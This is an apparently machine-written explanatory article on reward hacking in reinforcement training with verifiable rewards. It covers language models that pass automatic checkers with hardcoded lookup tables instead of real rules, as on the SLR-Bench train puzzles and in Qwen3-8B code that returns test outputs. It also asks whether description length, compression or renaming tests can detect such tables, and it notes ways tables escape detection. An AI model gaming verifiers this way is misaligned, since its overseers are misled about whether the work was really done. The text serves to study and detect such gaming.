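# Description length as a detector of lookup-table solutions in reinforcement training

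## What is a lookup-table solution, and does reinforcement training produce them?

Developers train many language models by reinforcement learning against an automatic checker, a program that marks the model's answers. Training then makes the rewarded answers more likely. When the checker tests a fixed set of known cases, a model can earn the reward with a lookup-table solution, which lists the answers to those cases instead of stating a rule that also covers new ones. One proposed way to catch these solutions uses description length, the number of bits it takes to write an object down in a fixed language. A list gets longer with each case it has to cover and a rule does not, so a list should stand out by its size.

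Whether description length can detect lookup tables depends partly on theory and partly on whether reinforcement training produces them, and in what form. The most direct evidence comes from a set of logic puzzles about trains.

### How a checker comes to reward a list

The training method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) describes it as follows. The model receives a prompt x and samples a response y. A verifier, the program that checks the response, returns R(x, y) = 1 if it accepts the response and 0 if it rejects it. The verifier may compare the response with a known solution or run the response's code against tests. Training then changes the model's parameters to raise the average of R, which is the probability that the verifier accepts.

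A separate quantity, c(x, y), represents whether the response does the intended task, and training never observes it. When R = 1 and c = 0, the verifier has accepted an error. The training objective contains R but not c, so it treats that error the same as a correct response. Average reward can therefore rise while performance on the real task falls. Researchers use the term reward hacking for earning reward by exploiting what the verifier fails to check instead of doing the intended task. Some forms are crude, such as overwriting the tests or patching the scoring function. A lookup table leaves the tests and scoring function unchanged and earns reward by producing outputs that pass the verifier's checks.

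Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, give a small example. The model reads that train0 has a red car and travels east, and that train1 has a blue car and travels west. Its job is to write a rule for the eastbound trains in Prolog, a programming language for logic. The intended answer is "a train is eastbound if it has a red car":

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

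The lookup table is two bare facts:

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

When run as programs, the rule and the list both classify train0 as eastbound and train1 as not eastbound. Both therefore pass an extensional check, which only tests whether the output is correct on the listed cases. If a third train arrives with a red car, the rule classifies it, but the list has no entry for it.

An extensional check, which judges a rule by the labels it produces, is still useful because a correct rule can be written in many ways. One can reorder its conditions, rename its variables or replace it with a logically equivalent rule, and a checker that compared the text with a reference solution would reject all of these versions. An extensional check accepts them, but it also accepts a list of the correct labels.

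The same thing happens in programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, includes a function that Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, wrote after reinforcement training on an exercise with two visible tests. The function returns 6 if the input matches the first test's list, 14 if it matches the second's, and 0 for anything else. Programmers call this hardcoding. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) defines it as taking answers from the test cases instead of computing them, whether through a dictionary, a chain of if-statements or a single constant that matches a test's expected output. The definition excludes code that treats small inputs separately as part of a real algorithm, which matters because many legitimate functions contain a few special cases.

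### Tables on the page and answers in the weights

A model can also store a lookup table in its weights without writing it out. If its training text included a benchmark's questions and answers, it may have memorised them, and its output is then a bare answer that looks like any other. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes what seems to be such a case. After RLVR with deliberately incorrect rewards, Qwen3-8B still improved substantially across six benchmarks, while scores for LLaMA-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B stayed low. Qwen3-8B could also complete benchmark items from a partial prompt, and was more accurate when it saw more of the item. The likely explanation is that the items had leaked into Qwen's training text and that reinforcement learning, even with incorrect rewards, pushed the model towards recalling them.

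The answer "42" has the same length whether a model derived it or memorized it, so output length can reveal a lookup table only if the model writes the table out. Below, "lookup-table solution" means one in which the table is written out.

For written tables, too, length must be combined with information from outside the training record. Moya and colleagues prove a limit on what anyone can learn from that record, even when it includes every prompt, response and verdict, along with the model's parameters and gradients. Suppose every accepted response is correct in one world and some accepted responses are errors in another, while the verifier is the same in both. The verdicts are then the same, so training runs the same way and the record has the same distribution. A monitor that reads only the record therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds.

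The length of a response can be computed from the record, so the proof also covers a length detector. Such a detector adds the assumption that correct answers to this kind of task are compact. That assumption is safe for the train puzzles, because a program generated each puzzle from a short rule, but it has to be justified for other tasks.

### The train puzzles and the renaming test

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) turns the puzzles into a benchmark, SLR-Bench, with about 19,000 tasks across twenty levels of difficulty. For each task, a generator first picks a hidden rule, so a true rule always exists. It then draws trains at random and labels them by the rule until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. Tasks range from two trains and a rule with one condition at level 1 to 32 trains and a rule with five conditions at level 20. At level 20, a list needs a line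 for each of the sixteen eastbound trains, though its length in bits depends on the language it is written in.

The prompt includes an instruction to find the shortest correct rule, the one with the fewest conditions, but the original checker did not reward shorter rules. It ran the answer as a Prolog program and gave full marks if the program derived every eastbound train and no westbound one, with a partial score for the share of trains classified correctly.

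In 2026, Helff and colleagues introduced a method called isomorphic perturbation testing to tell rules from lists on these tasks. It checks the model's single answer twice. The first check is the ordinary extensional one. For the second, a program renames every train and car, one to one, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, and leaves the colours, lengths and other attributes alone. The puzzle keeps its structure, so a rule about red cars still labels t1 correctly, but a list that mentions train0 fails because nothing has that name any more. An answer that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test requires no access to the model's weights or reasoning, so it works on commercial models.

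The renaming test assumes that a lookup table has to use names. An answer could instead identify each eastbound train by a full description of its cars, which would effectively still be a table but would survive the renaming. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), an agent's lookup table of compiler outputs passed a check based on renaming and scored 1,247, against 289 for the best honest solution. The shortcut counts on SLR-Bench are therefore best read as a minimum.

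### What the models did

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 test tasks, 250 in each of four tiers, with one attempt per task. The table shows some of their results. The last column is the share of hard tasks on which the model found a rule that passed the renamed check.

| Model | Shortcuts, basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard tasks solved by a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
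| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |

GPT-5 nano, the smallest of OpenAI's GPT-5 models, took a shortcut on 184 of the 250 hard tasks, while GPT-5 did so on one. Every rule that passes the renamed check also passes the ordinary, extensional check. Under the extensional check alone, GPT-5 nano would therefore have scored about 77% on the hard tier and GPT-5 about 50%, although GPT-5 found real rules on half the tasks and GPT-5 nano on almost none.

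Shortcuts are more common on harder puzzles. The paper's table lists 41 on the lower ten levels and 459 on the upper ten. GPT-5 nano accounts for 368 of those 500 and GPT-5 mini for 115, leaving 17 for all the other models. The trend with difficulty is real, but it comes mostly from two small models made by one company. Helff and colleagues suggest that small models have a weaker grasp of the task's purpose, and that listing becomes attractive when induction is too hard because it is better than getting no reward. That seems plausible, though the counts alone can't rule out some difference in how OpenAI trained the models.

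Reasoning effort, the amount of text a model produces for itself before answering, has a similar effect in GPT-5 mini. The model took no shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium effort and 83 at high effort. Helff and colleagues suggest that extra computation may go into finding exploits. But the share of hard tasks that the model solved with a real rule also rose from low to high effort, from 8% to 44%. Perhaps the model submits a wrong rule and stops at low effort, while at higher effort it tests its rule against the trains, finds that it fails, and falls back on a shortcut that will pass.

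Some of the lists stated bare facts, one per train. Others had the form of a rule, with a variable and a set of conditions, but the conditions only named particular cars. The renaming test detects both kinds. Helff and colleagues find the second kind more worrying because it resembles a valid answer, and they raise the possibility that training also rewards concealment.

### Two training runs that differ in the verifier

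Finished models differ in many ways besides RLVR, so comparing them cannot show that RLVR causes the behaviour. Helff and colleagues therefore trained two copies of OLMo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo-3 model that had not yet gone through RLVR. They applied the standard OLMo-3 reinforcement recipe to SLR-Bench tasks and varied only the reward, which came from the extensional check for one copy and the renamed check for the other. Each run lasted about 500 steps and took roughly two days on 64 H100 processors.

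During both runs they recorded the reward each checker would have given, out of a maximum of 10. In the copy trained on the extensional check, the two rewards moved together until about step 250. After that, the extensional reward kept rising while the renamed reward levelled off, and by step 500 the gap had reached about 3.5 points. In the copy trained on the renamed check, the gap stayed near zero throughout.

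This is the strongest evidence in the paper. The runs differed only in their verifier, the gap appeared only where the verifier could not distinguish a list from a rule, and changing the verifier removed the gap. But there was only one run per verifier, on a fairly small model, so the result shows that the effect can happen but gives little idea of how often it would, or how it would look in a model many times larger.

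The training runs support the claim that RLVR on this kind of task, against a check that a list can pass, can teach a model to write lists. The broader claim in the paper's abstract, that shortcuts are specific to models with RLVR training, needs qualification. It is consistent with the comparison, in which no model without such training took a shortcut, but OpenAI does not publish its methods, and the paper marks the training of all the OpenAI models as presumed. RLVR is also evidently not sufficient by itself to produce shortcuts. Of the three OLMo models, whose training is public, OLMo-3 7B and OLMo-3 32B went through RLVR and took no shortcuts in 1,000 tasks each, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer course of RLVR, took 13.

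All of these results come from one family of puzzles, and nobody has shown that the counts carry over to mathematics or causal reasoning. Three counts in the paper's text also differ by one from those in its table, which doesn't affect the conclusions. Helff and colleagues write of 40 shortcuts on the lower levels, 458 on the upper levels and 84 for GPT-5 mini at high effort, while the table gives 41, 459 and 83.

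### Newer models on the leaderboard

AIML-TUDA's public *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, run by the same group as the paper, had grown to 56 model settings by mid-July 2026. Its results are less consistent than the paper's. OpenAI's o3 Mini took 140 shortcuts, 102 of them on hard tasks, and its open model GPT-OSS 120B took 57 at medium effort. But GPT-5.4 Mini took none, nor did Gemini 3 Flash Preview, whose average accuracy of 80.8% is close to GPT-5's 81.8%. No Gemini model on the leaderboard took more than one. Only nine settings took ten or more, eight of them with OpenAI models and the ninth with OLMo-3.1. The leaderboard includes no Claude models and no OpenAI models newer than GPT-5.4 Mini.

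More reasoning effort does not always produce more shortcuts. GPT-5 nano produces 70 shortcuts at low effort, 368 at medium and 325 at high, while GPT-OSS 120B produces 4, 57 and 11. Past some point, more effort may let the model find the real rule instead of producing a list.

SLR-Bench now comes with a better checker. According to AIML-TUDA's tool page, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the dataset includes both validation programs. The "validation_program" field holds the isomorphic (renamed) check, and the extensional check is still available under a name that warns that it lets shortcuts through.

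### Does training create the habit or find it?

A rival explanation of accepted errors is that reinforcement learning only rewards mistakes the model was already making. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) provides the most careful evidence for it. Zhang trained a code model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 small Python exercises, five times for 400 steps each. In one arm, the reward came from the exercises' original tests, about three per task, and in the other from a larger automatic set of about a hundred per task. The original tests did reward wrong programs. Zhang's audit found that nearly half of the 2,821 rewarded responses that failed the larger set were actually wrong. But their share stayed level from the first steps of training, and the model produced the same wrong outputs before training. After training, the two arms differed by only 0.20 percentage points on exercises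 they had not seen.

These wrong programs were not lookup tables. They read as honest attempts with a bug, and each bug fitted the gaps in one task's tests. That difference may explain why the results diverge. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) studied it in a network small enough to compute exactly, which learns 64 multiplication problems from a verifier that also accepts one wrong answer per problem. The experiment varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. At the start, about 13% of rewarded responses were wrong. When each wrong answer worked on a single problem, training cut that share to 2.5%. When one wrong answer worked on all 64, the share ended at 16% on average, but the ten runs varied widely and several finished below their starting share. With the learning rate tripled, all ten runs ended well above the starting share.

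All the problems share one set of parameters, so each problem that accepts a given wrong answer pushes the model towards it everywhere, and each problem that rejects it pushes the model away. If a bug rewards a wrong answer on only one exercise, training on all the others discourages that answer. Listing the trains, by contrast, is rewarded on every puzzle in the benchmark. The lists differ from puzzle to puzzle, but Li and colleagues argue that the answers only need to come from the same machinery, not to have identical text. They offer this only as a hypothesis about why earlier studies disagree, and a network that picks among a hundred two-digit strings is very different from a language model that writes Prolog.

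The OLMo run fits Li and colleagues' account reasonably well. The released OLMo-3 7B, which shares its starting point with the two experimental copies, wrote no detectable list in 1,000 tasks, so any such behavior before training must have been rare. It went undetected for the first half of the run and then spread quickly. If Li and colleagues are right, lookup tables should be most common where a single extensional check covers a whole family of tasks, and less common where each task's tests leak in a different way.

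## Why would a lookup table need a longer description than a rule?

A lookup table grows with every case it lists, so it eventually becomes longer than any fixed rule. How many cases that takes depends on the length of each entry, which varies greatly with how the table identifies its cases.

### Counting bits on the train puzzle

The red-car rule in Helff and colleagues' small example has eight symbols in Prolog: eastbound, T, has_car, T, C, car_color, C and red. The brackets and commas add no information, because each predicate always takes the same number of arguments and a reader could put them back. If the vocabulary has 32 symbols, each symbol takes 5 bits, since 2^5 = 32, and the rule takes 40 bits.

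A listed fact such as `eastbound(train0)` has two symbols and takes 10 bits. With four eastbound trains, the list is as long as the rule, and a fifth makes it longer. Westbound trains need no entries, because the checker only requires that the program not derive them as eastbound.

The choice of 5 bits per symbol is arbitrary, but it doesn't affect which description is shorter. At 7 bits per symbol, the rule and the list would grow in the same proportion and still be equally long at four trains. If each of the five conditions in a level-20 SLR-Bench rule takes three symbols, as both conditions do in the example, the rule has 17 symbols and takes up 85 bits, compared with 160 bits for a list of the sixteen eastbound trains. At level 1 there is only one eastbound train, so the list is a single 10-bit fact and any rule is longer. Length can therefore be used to detect lists only on the harder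 puzzles, where most of the lists appeared.

When a list is disguised as rules, a condition such as `has_car(T,car0_1)` takes three symbols, or 15 bits, while a bare fact takes 10 bits. The disguise makes the list longer, so it is easier to detect by its size.

### Cheaper tables, dearer tables and the break-even point

A table can also take far fewer bits. If the reader already has the trains in a known order, the table can be a string with one bit per train, 1 for east and 0 for west. The largest SLR-Bench puzzles have 32 trains, so this string would be shorter than the 40-bit rule on every puzzle, and at level 20 it would be well under half the length of the 85-bit rule. Length can separate lists from rules on this benchmark only because the checker requires Prolog, where each label must come with a name.

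At the other extreme, a table can describe each case in full. In their textbook chapter *Occam's Razor*, Kearns and Vazirani calculate that such a table needs n + 1 bits per example, n for the input and one for the label. If 20 yes-or-no features describe a train, each entry takes 21 bits, so a table with two entries is already longer than the 40-bit rule. Tables of this kind could pass the renaming test, but they are also the ones that can be detected by length after the fewest entries.

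The general formula is simple. Let R be the length of the rule in bits and b the cost of one entry. A table with n entries costs bn bits, so it is longer than the rule when

n > R / b.

A table is about as long as a 40-bit rule when it has 4 entries of 10 bits, 40 entries of 1 bit or 2 entries of 21 bits. If the table needs some fixed code that the rule does not, we subtract the length of that code from the rule's length, R, before calculating the number of entries. Entries take more bits when the answers are not just yes or no. A whole number between 0 and 1,023 takes 10 bits if all values are equally likely, so even a table that stores only numerical answers is longer than a 40-bit rule after four cases.

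The n in the formula counts entries, and a table with a default answer may need far fewer entries than there are cases. In an example from *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the task is to recognise a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the known cases are all 31 strings of at most four digits, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A table that accepts those two strings and rejects everything else is right on all 31, and it can be shorter than a program that compares the lengths of the two blocks. Some functions also have no short rule, and their R is so large that no realistic set of tests reaches the break-even point.

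### Does the language matter?

All these figures are specific to one made-up language. Kolmogorov complexity is a measure of length that depends much less on the choice of language. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin arrived at this measure independently in the 1960s.

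Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates the idea with sequences of 10,000 bits. A sequence that repeats 0001 has very low complexity, because a one-line loop prints it. A sequence of fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. A sequence with about four times as many 0s as 1s, in no particular order, falls between the two and compresses to roughly 7,200 bits.

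The claim about coin tosses follows from counting. There are fewer than 2^k programs shorter than k bits, and each produces at most one sequence, so fewer than one sequence in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. The same holds for tables. If someone had labelled the trains by tossing a coin, there would almost certainly be no rule to find and no way to shorten the label string by much.

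Any general-purpose language can run programs written in another through an interpreter, so switching languages changes K(x) by at most the length of the interpreter, however long x is. This result, called the invariance theorem, helps with long objects but hardly at all with short ones, since an interpreter can easily take thousands of bits and the rule about red cars takes 40. Grünwald warns that on small samples the choice between hypotheses may depend on arbitrary details of the language's syntax. The choice of language can therefore determine whether the list or the rule is longer when there are five eastbound trains, but with five thousand, only a very unusual language would make the list of names shorter.

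A detector also has to measure the answer as the model wrote it rather than the answer's Kolmogorov complexity, because the two differ on the lists it needs to catch. If a 40-bit rule produced the labels, a short program can apply that rule to every train in the prompt and print the whole list. Given the prompt, the list's complexity is therefore only slightly higher than the rule's, no matter how many trains are on the list. A perfect compressor would find this program and remove the difference in length that the detector needs.

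Mathematicians have proved that no program can find the shortest description of every object, so the length of that description, K(x), is uncomputable. Any practical estimate, such as the size of a compressed file, is only an upper bound on K(x).

### Two-part codes

In 1978 the statistician Jorma Rissanen, inspired in part by Kolmogorov's work, proposed a version that people could use on real data, the minimum description length (MDL) principle. Its simplest form is the two-part code. Among the candidate hypotheses, one picks the H that minimises

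L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to write down the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to write down the data for someone who already has the hypothesis.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) treats description length as the length of a message from Alice to Bob. Both have the inputs, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. Suppose there are 100 trains, half of them eastbound. Alice can send the rule, which takes 40 bits. She can send the 100 labels without a hypothesis, which takes 100 bits. Or she can send a list of the eastbound trains as her hypothesis, which takes 500 bits. Bob needs nothing more after receiving either the rule or the list, but the list just moves the data into the hypothesis without compressing it.

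Two-part codes also handle answers that are partly rule and partly table. If the red-car rule fails on two of the 100 trains, Alice can send the rule and then name the exceptions. Identifying one train out of 100 takes about 7 bits, so the whole message takes about 54 bits, still far fewer than either table. A few special cases therefore add little to the description length of a program that otherwise follows a rule.

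L(H), the description length of a hypothesis, depends on the code used. The same hypothesis can be long in one code and short in another, so Grünwald writes that the procedure is "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Rissanen's later work largely removed this problem by measuring a whole family of hypotheses at once. In this refined version, the penalty depends on how many distinguishable hypotheses the family contains, and nobody has to choose a code for each one. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) presents the theory without requiring any knowledge of data compression. But detecting a lookup table means measuring a single solution, which requires the older version and a justified choice of code.

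### What a short answer guarantees

The argument so far doesn't connect short descriptions with being right about new cases. Kearns and Vazirani raise this problem, noting that science aims to predict future observations, not just to describe past ones briefly. *Occam's razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987) supplied the connection by showing that, in a standard mathematical model of learning, any efficient method for finding a nearly shortest hypothesis consistent with the observations is also an efficient method for learning to predict.

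Under Kearns and Vazirani's condition, the hypothesis may get longer as the number of examples m rises, but no faster than m^β for some β below 1. Growth with the square root of m is acceptable, for instance. A table grows in direct proportion to m, so β = 1 and the guarantee no longer holds. As β approaches 1, the number of examples the theorem requires goes to infinity.

Yang and colleagues give a version with exact constants. Suppose the m known cases are drawn independently from some distribution, and an answer is wrong on a share p of that distribution. The chance that it gets all m cases right is (1 − p)^m, which is at most e^(−pm). With p = 0.1 and m = 500, that is less than one in 10^21, so a particular wrong answer almost never fits by luck. But a learner picks from a vast number of possible answers after seeing the cases, and among enough wrong answers some will fit.

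The proof deals with this by adding up the chances for all possible answers, a step called a union bound, and it uses length to keep the sum small. For an answer of L bits, set the threshold

ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where δ is the risk of failure that one is willing to accept. If the answer's true error is above ε, the chance that it fits all m cases is at most e^(−εm), which works out at δ × 2^(−L). Now suppose the code is prefix-free, which means that no codeword is the beginning of another. The Kraft inequality, a basic result of coding theory, then guarantees that the values of 2^(−L) for all codewords add up to at most 1. The chances therefore add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every answer that fits all m cases has a true error of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

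The table applies this to 500 trains, 250 of them eastbound, with δ = 0.05.

| Answer | Length in bits | Upper bound on error |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about red cars | 40 | 0.06 |
| One bit per label | 500 | 0.70 |
| List of eastbound trains, 10 bits each | 2,500 | 3.5 |

An error rate cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 3.5 guarantees nothing, and a bound of 0.70 is worse than guessing. More cases would not help either table. Each new train adds one bit to the label string and increases m by one, so the label string's bound approaches ln 2, about 0.69, as the sample grows. The rule stays at 40 bits, so its bound falls to about 0.01 at 3,000 trains. An answer can have a guaranteed error below 10% only if it uses less than about one bit for every seven cases.

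A single SLR-Bench puzzle is far too small for the theorem to be useful. With 32 trains, the bound is 0.96 for a 40-bit rule and 1.9 for an 85-bit rule, so the theorem cannot certify even the true rule at level 20.

### What the guarantee assumes

The cases must be independent draws from a single distribution, and the guarantee covers only new cases from that distribution. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls independence the only assumption in the theory that nobody can verify. The train puzzles do not quite meet it, because the generator keeps drawing until it has equal numbers of eastbound and westbound trains. Unit tests for code are further from meeting it, because programmers pick them by hand, often to cover edge cases, instead of randomly sampling the inputs that users will supply.

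An answer that meets the bound can still fail when the distribution changes. The two-string table for blocks of 0s and 1s is perfect on strings of up to four digits but rejects every longer string that it should accept. Yang and colleagues saw something similar when they trained small Transformers, the type of network behind language models, to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions from full written-out workings. Accuracy was at least 99.6% on held-out expressions whose workings were no longer than those in training, but 14.2% when the workings were one and a half to two times the training limit. Guessing a digit would give about 10%.

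The other assumption is that the code was fixed before anyone saw the data, as Langford stresses. Otherwise, one could define a language in which the list for this puzzle is a one-bit command. The label string in the table above does not strictly meet this requirement, because its bits can't be interpreted without the sample. Adding the names would only make the string longer and its bound worse. The code must also be prefix-free. For the rule, adding an end symbol is enough, and this raises its length to 45 bits and its bound from 0.06 to 0.07.

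This form of the bound also requires an answer that fits every known case. Langford gives a version for answers that miss some, which adds √[(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)] to the error rate on the known cases. For the 40-bit rule and 500 trains, the added term is about 0.18, nearly three times the bound for a perfect fit, so even a few misses weaken the guarantee considerably.

### Why a long answer can still be right

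The bound is an upper limit, so a figure of 3.5 for the list means only that the theorem guarantees nothing about it. The list does fail, but that is because it treats every new train as not eastbound. If half of the new trains go east, it is wrong about half the time. The proof does not show that a long program must behave this way.

*"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (Shalizi, 2010) explains that the proof depends on how few programs are considered, not on how simple they are. Short programs get a good bound because there are few of them, so there are few chances for a wrong one to fit by luck. Any other equally small set would get as good a bound. Suppose someone picks 1,000 programs, each a million bits long, before seeing any data. A code made for this set needs only 10 bits to identify each program. If one of the programs then fits all 500 cases, its error is at most 0.02 with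 the same 95% confidence, which is a better guarantee than the 40-bit rule gets.

Testing on fresh cases can also provide a guarantee for a long program, because Langford's test-set bound does not depend on length. If a program was fixed beforehand and gets 100 new, independent cases right, its error is at most 3% with 95% confidence, whether its description takes 40 bits or 40 million. Langford also proves that in some learning problems nobody can improve much on the length-based bound without further information, which fresh cases provide.

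Sterkenburg (2026), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, makes a similar distinction in the philosophy of science. Sterkenburg justifies a preference for simplicity as a means to an end, without assuming that the truth is simple, because a guarantee of this kind requires searching a limited set of hypotheses. Sterkenburg agrees that a small set of very complex hypotheses is just as limited, but suggests that simplicity often goes along with the guarantee because, under most measures of complexity, there are fewer simple objects than complex ones.

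The bound therefore gives a detector no reason to suspect a long answer on a task whose honest answers vary widely in length.

Sterkenburg also gives an example that shows why description length should be counted in bits, not symbols. The example is a rule that classifies a number x by the sign of sin(αx). The formula has one adjustable number, α, yet for arbitrarily large sets of points, some value of α reproduces any labelling. There are 2^n ways to label n points, so α needs at least 2^n distinguishable values. For most labellings, writing α down therefore takes about n bits or more, which is at least roughly as long as the list of labels. The formula is in effect a lookup table with the labels stored in the digits of α, but counting symbols would make it look like a very short rule.

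### The length of an answer and the length of a network

The description length discussed so far is that of the answer a model writes. One can also consider the description length of the model itself, meaning the number of bits needed to write down its weights. The same weights produce both rules and lists, so we cannot tell from their description length which one a given answer is. This length may be relevant to tables that a network has memorised internally, but it is much harder to measure. Shaw and colleagues point out that anyone can compute the length of a program, but it is less clear how to measure the complexity of the function that a neural network computes.

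In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) used description length as a penalty when training networks small enough to encode completely. Regularisation adds a penalty for complexity to the quantity that training minimises. The usual penalties, L1 and L2, depend on the size of the weights. Abudy and colleagues object that a small weight can still "smuggle" information in its digits, much as α does in the sine example. Their penalty is the number of bits needed to encode the network's units, connections and weights, with each weight stored as a fraction. A weight of 1/10 takes few bits, while 0.02234 is smaller but needs more, because it is stored as 1,117/50,000.

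The experiments compared the penalties on six artificial languages, such as strings of matched brackets or a fragment of English. Each search began with a population that included a "golden" network that already solved the task, and a genetic algorithm then mutated and selected networks by their penalised score. In all six tasks, the winning network under the MDL penalty came closest to the best possible score on test strings. For the English fragment, the golden network took 870 bits to describe. The winner under MDL took 414 bits and scored 2.0% worse than the theoretical optimum on test strings. The winner under L1 took 1,215 bits and scored 12.6% worse. With only a cap on size, the winner took 2,625 bits and scored 39.4% worse, even though it fitted the training strings 4.0% better than the true grammar does, which suggests that it had memorised accidents of the sample.

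These results show that an MDL objective can keep a correct solution once the search has it. They provide less evidence that it can find one, since the search included the golden network from the start. The bit count is also not differentiable, so it does not work with gradient descent, the method used to train language models. Abudy and colleagues did not test it on Transformers.

The gradient-descent runs, which used the other penalties or none, also show that a network's description length can be only loosely related to its performance. For the language of a's followed by an equal number of b's, a correct network took about 274 bits to describe before training and more than 5,500 afterward under every setting, because its weights had drifted from simple fractions to long ones. Its score on test strings still stayed within half a percent of the optimum.

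Shaw and colleagues built a description-length objective for Transformers that gradient descent can use. They proved that, as the Transformer's size and working space increase, the minimum of some objectives of this kind approaches the best that any two-part code can achieve, up to a constant. On an algorithmic task, their objective favoured a compact, hand-built solution that generalised well, but standard optimisers starting from random weights did not find it.

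## How can description length be estimated for a real answer or program?

Every practical estimate of description length is only an upper bound, so it can show that a short description exists but can't rule one out. A file that doesn't shrink may still have a shorter description that the compressor can't find. An answer that looks incompressible is therefore only weak evidence of a lookup table.

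### Why estimates err on one side

Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a procedure for estimating the complexity of a string x. It runs every program up to about the length of x for t steps each, and the estimate is the length of the shortest one that has printed x and halted. The estimate never rises as t increases, and at some t it reaches the true value. But nobody can tell when, because a shorter program that is still running might later print x.

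No program can compute the complexity of every string. Suppose a 10,000-bit program could. A second program could then use it to check all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity of at least a million bits. The second program needs only the first program, a loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits, so it would be little more than 10,000 bits long. But it would print a string that has no description shorter than a million bits, which is a contradiction. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) notes that the same argument also rules out useful lower bounds. If a program outputs only guaranteed lower bounds on complexity, those bounds must stay below some fixed number, however complex the inputs are.

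Pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short seed into a long string, are an extreme example. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) explains that no feasible computation can distinguish a strong generator's output from coin tosses. If someone labelled 10,000 trains with such a generator, the labels could be described in a few thousand bits at most, but no practical compressor would shrink them.

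Vitányi assumes that natural data contain few deep regularities of this kind, so a good compressor gets close to the true value. He gives the digits of π as an example of what the assumption excludes. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary text, but less so for the expected outputs in a set of programming tests. A short computation can produce a list of primes or checksums, but a compressor that looks for repeated strings would find almost none of that structure.

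For very small objects, one can search all short programs. *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference* (2026) does this up to a fixed length, in a language with five instructions and a halt symbol. But the number of programs doubles with each extra bit, so a search up to the 40 bits of the red-car rule would cover about two trillion programs. Zenil proposed a popular shortcut in 2011, which estimates a string's complexity from how often small machines print it. Vitányi objects that the theorem behind this method holds only up to an unknown constant, which is probably far larger than 100 bits, while the complexities in the method's experiments are mostly below 20 bits.

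### Ten facts and a rule

Practical measures of description length can rank the same two answers in opposite orders. In a train puzzle with ten eastbound trains, an answer that lists every train starts `eastbound(train0).eastbound(train1).` and continues to train9. Written without line breaks, it is 180 characters long. An answer that gives the rule `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` is 47 characters long.

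Compressors such as zlib and gzip replace a repeated string with a reference to its earlier copy, then use shorter codes for common symbols. A simplified version that skips the second step is easy to work out by hand. It writes each new character in 9 bits, one to mark it as new and eight for the character. It replaces a repeat of three or more characters with a 17-bit reference, with one bit to mark it as a reference, eight for how far back the earlier copy starts and eight for its length.

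The first fact in the list has 18 new characters and takes 162 bits. Each of the next nine facts differs from the one before only in its digit, so it takes one reference and one new character, or 26 bits. The final bracket and full stop add 18 bits, for a total of 414. The only repeat of at least three characters in the rule is "car", so the rule takes 44 new characters and one reference, or 413 bits.

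Now suppose the compressor has already processed the visible labels, which are the same ten facts in the same order. It can then encode the whole list as a single 17-bit reference. The rule can copy only `eastbound(` from the labels, so it still takes 340 bits.

| Measure | List of ten facts | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Characters | 180 | 47 |
| Predicates, variables and constants | 20 | 8 |
| Compressed size | 414 bits | 413 bits |
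| Compressed size as a share of the original | 29% | 110% |
| Compressed size given the visible labels | 17 bits | 340 bits |

The list is much longer than the rule by the first two measures. Their compressed sizes are practically equal, and the rule scores higher on the last two measures. A detector that flags long outputs would catch this list, but one that flags high compression ratios would flag the rule.

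Compression also raises the number of facts at which the list becomes longer than the rule, from three to ten. Every fact adds 144 bits without compression, but every further fact adds only 26 bits with it, because the facts are nearly identical. The compressor therefore removes most of the length that would have made the list detectable.

### Counting characters, tokens and nodes

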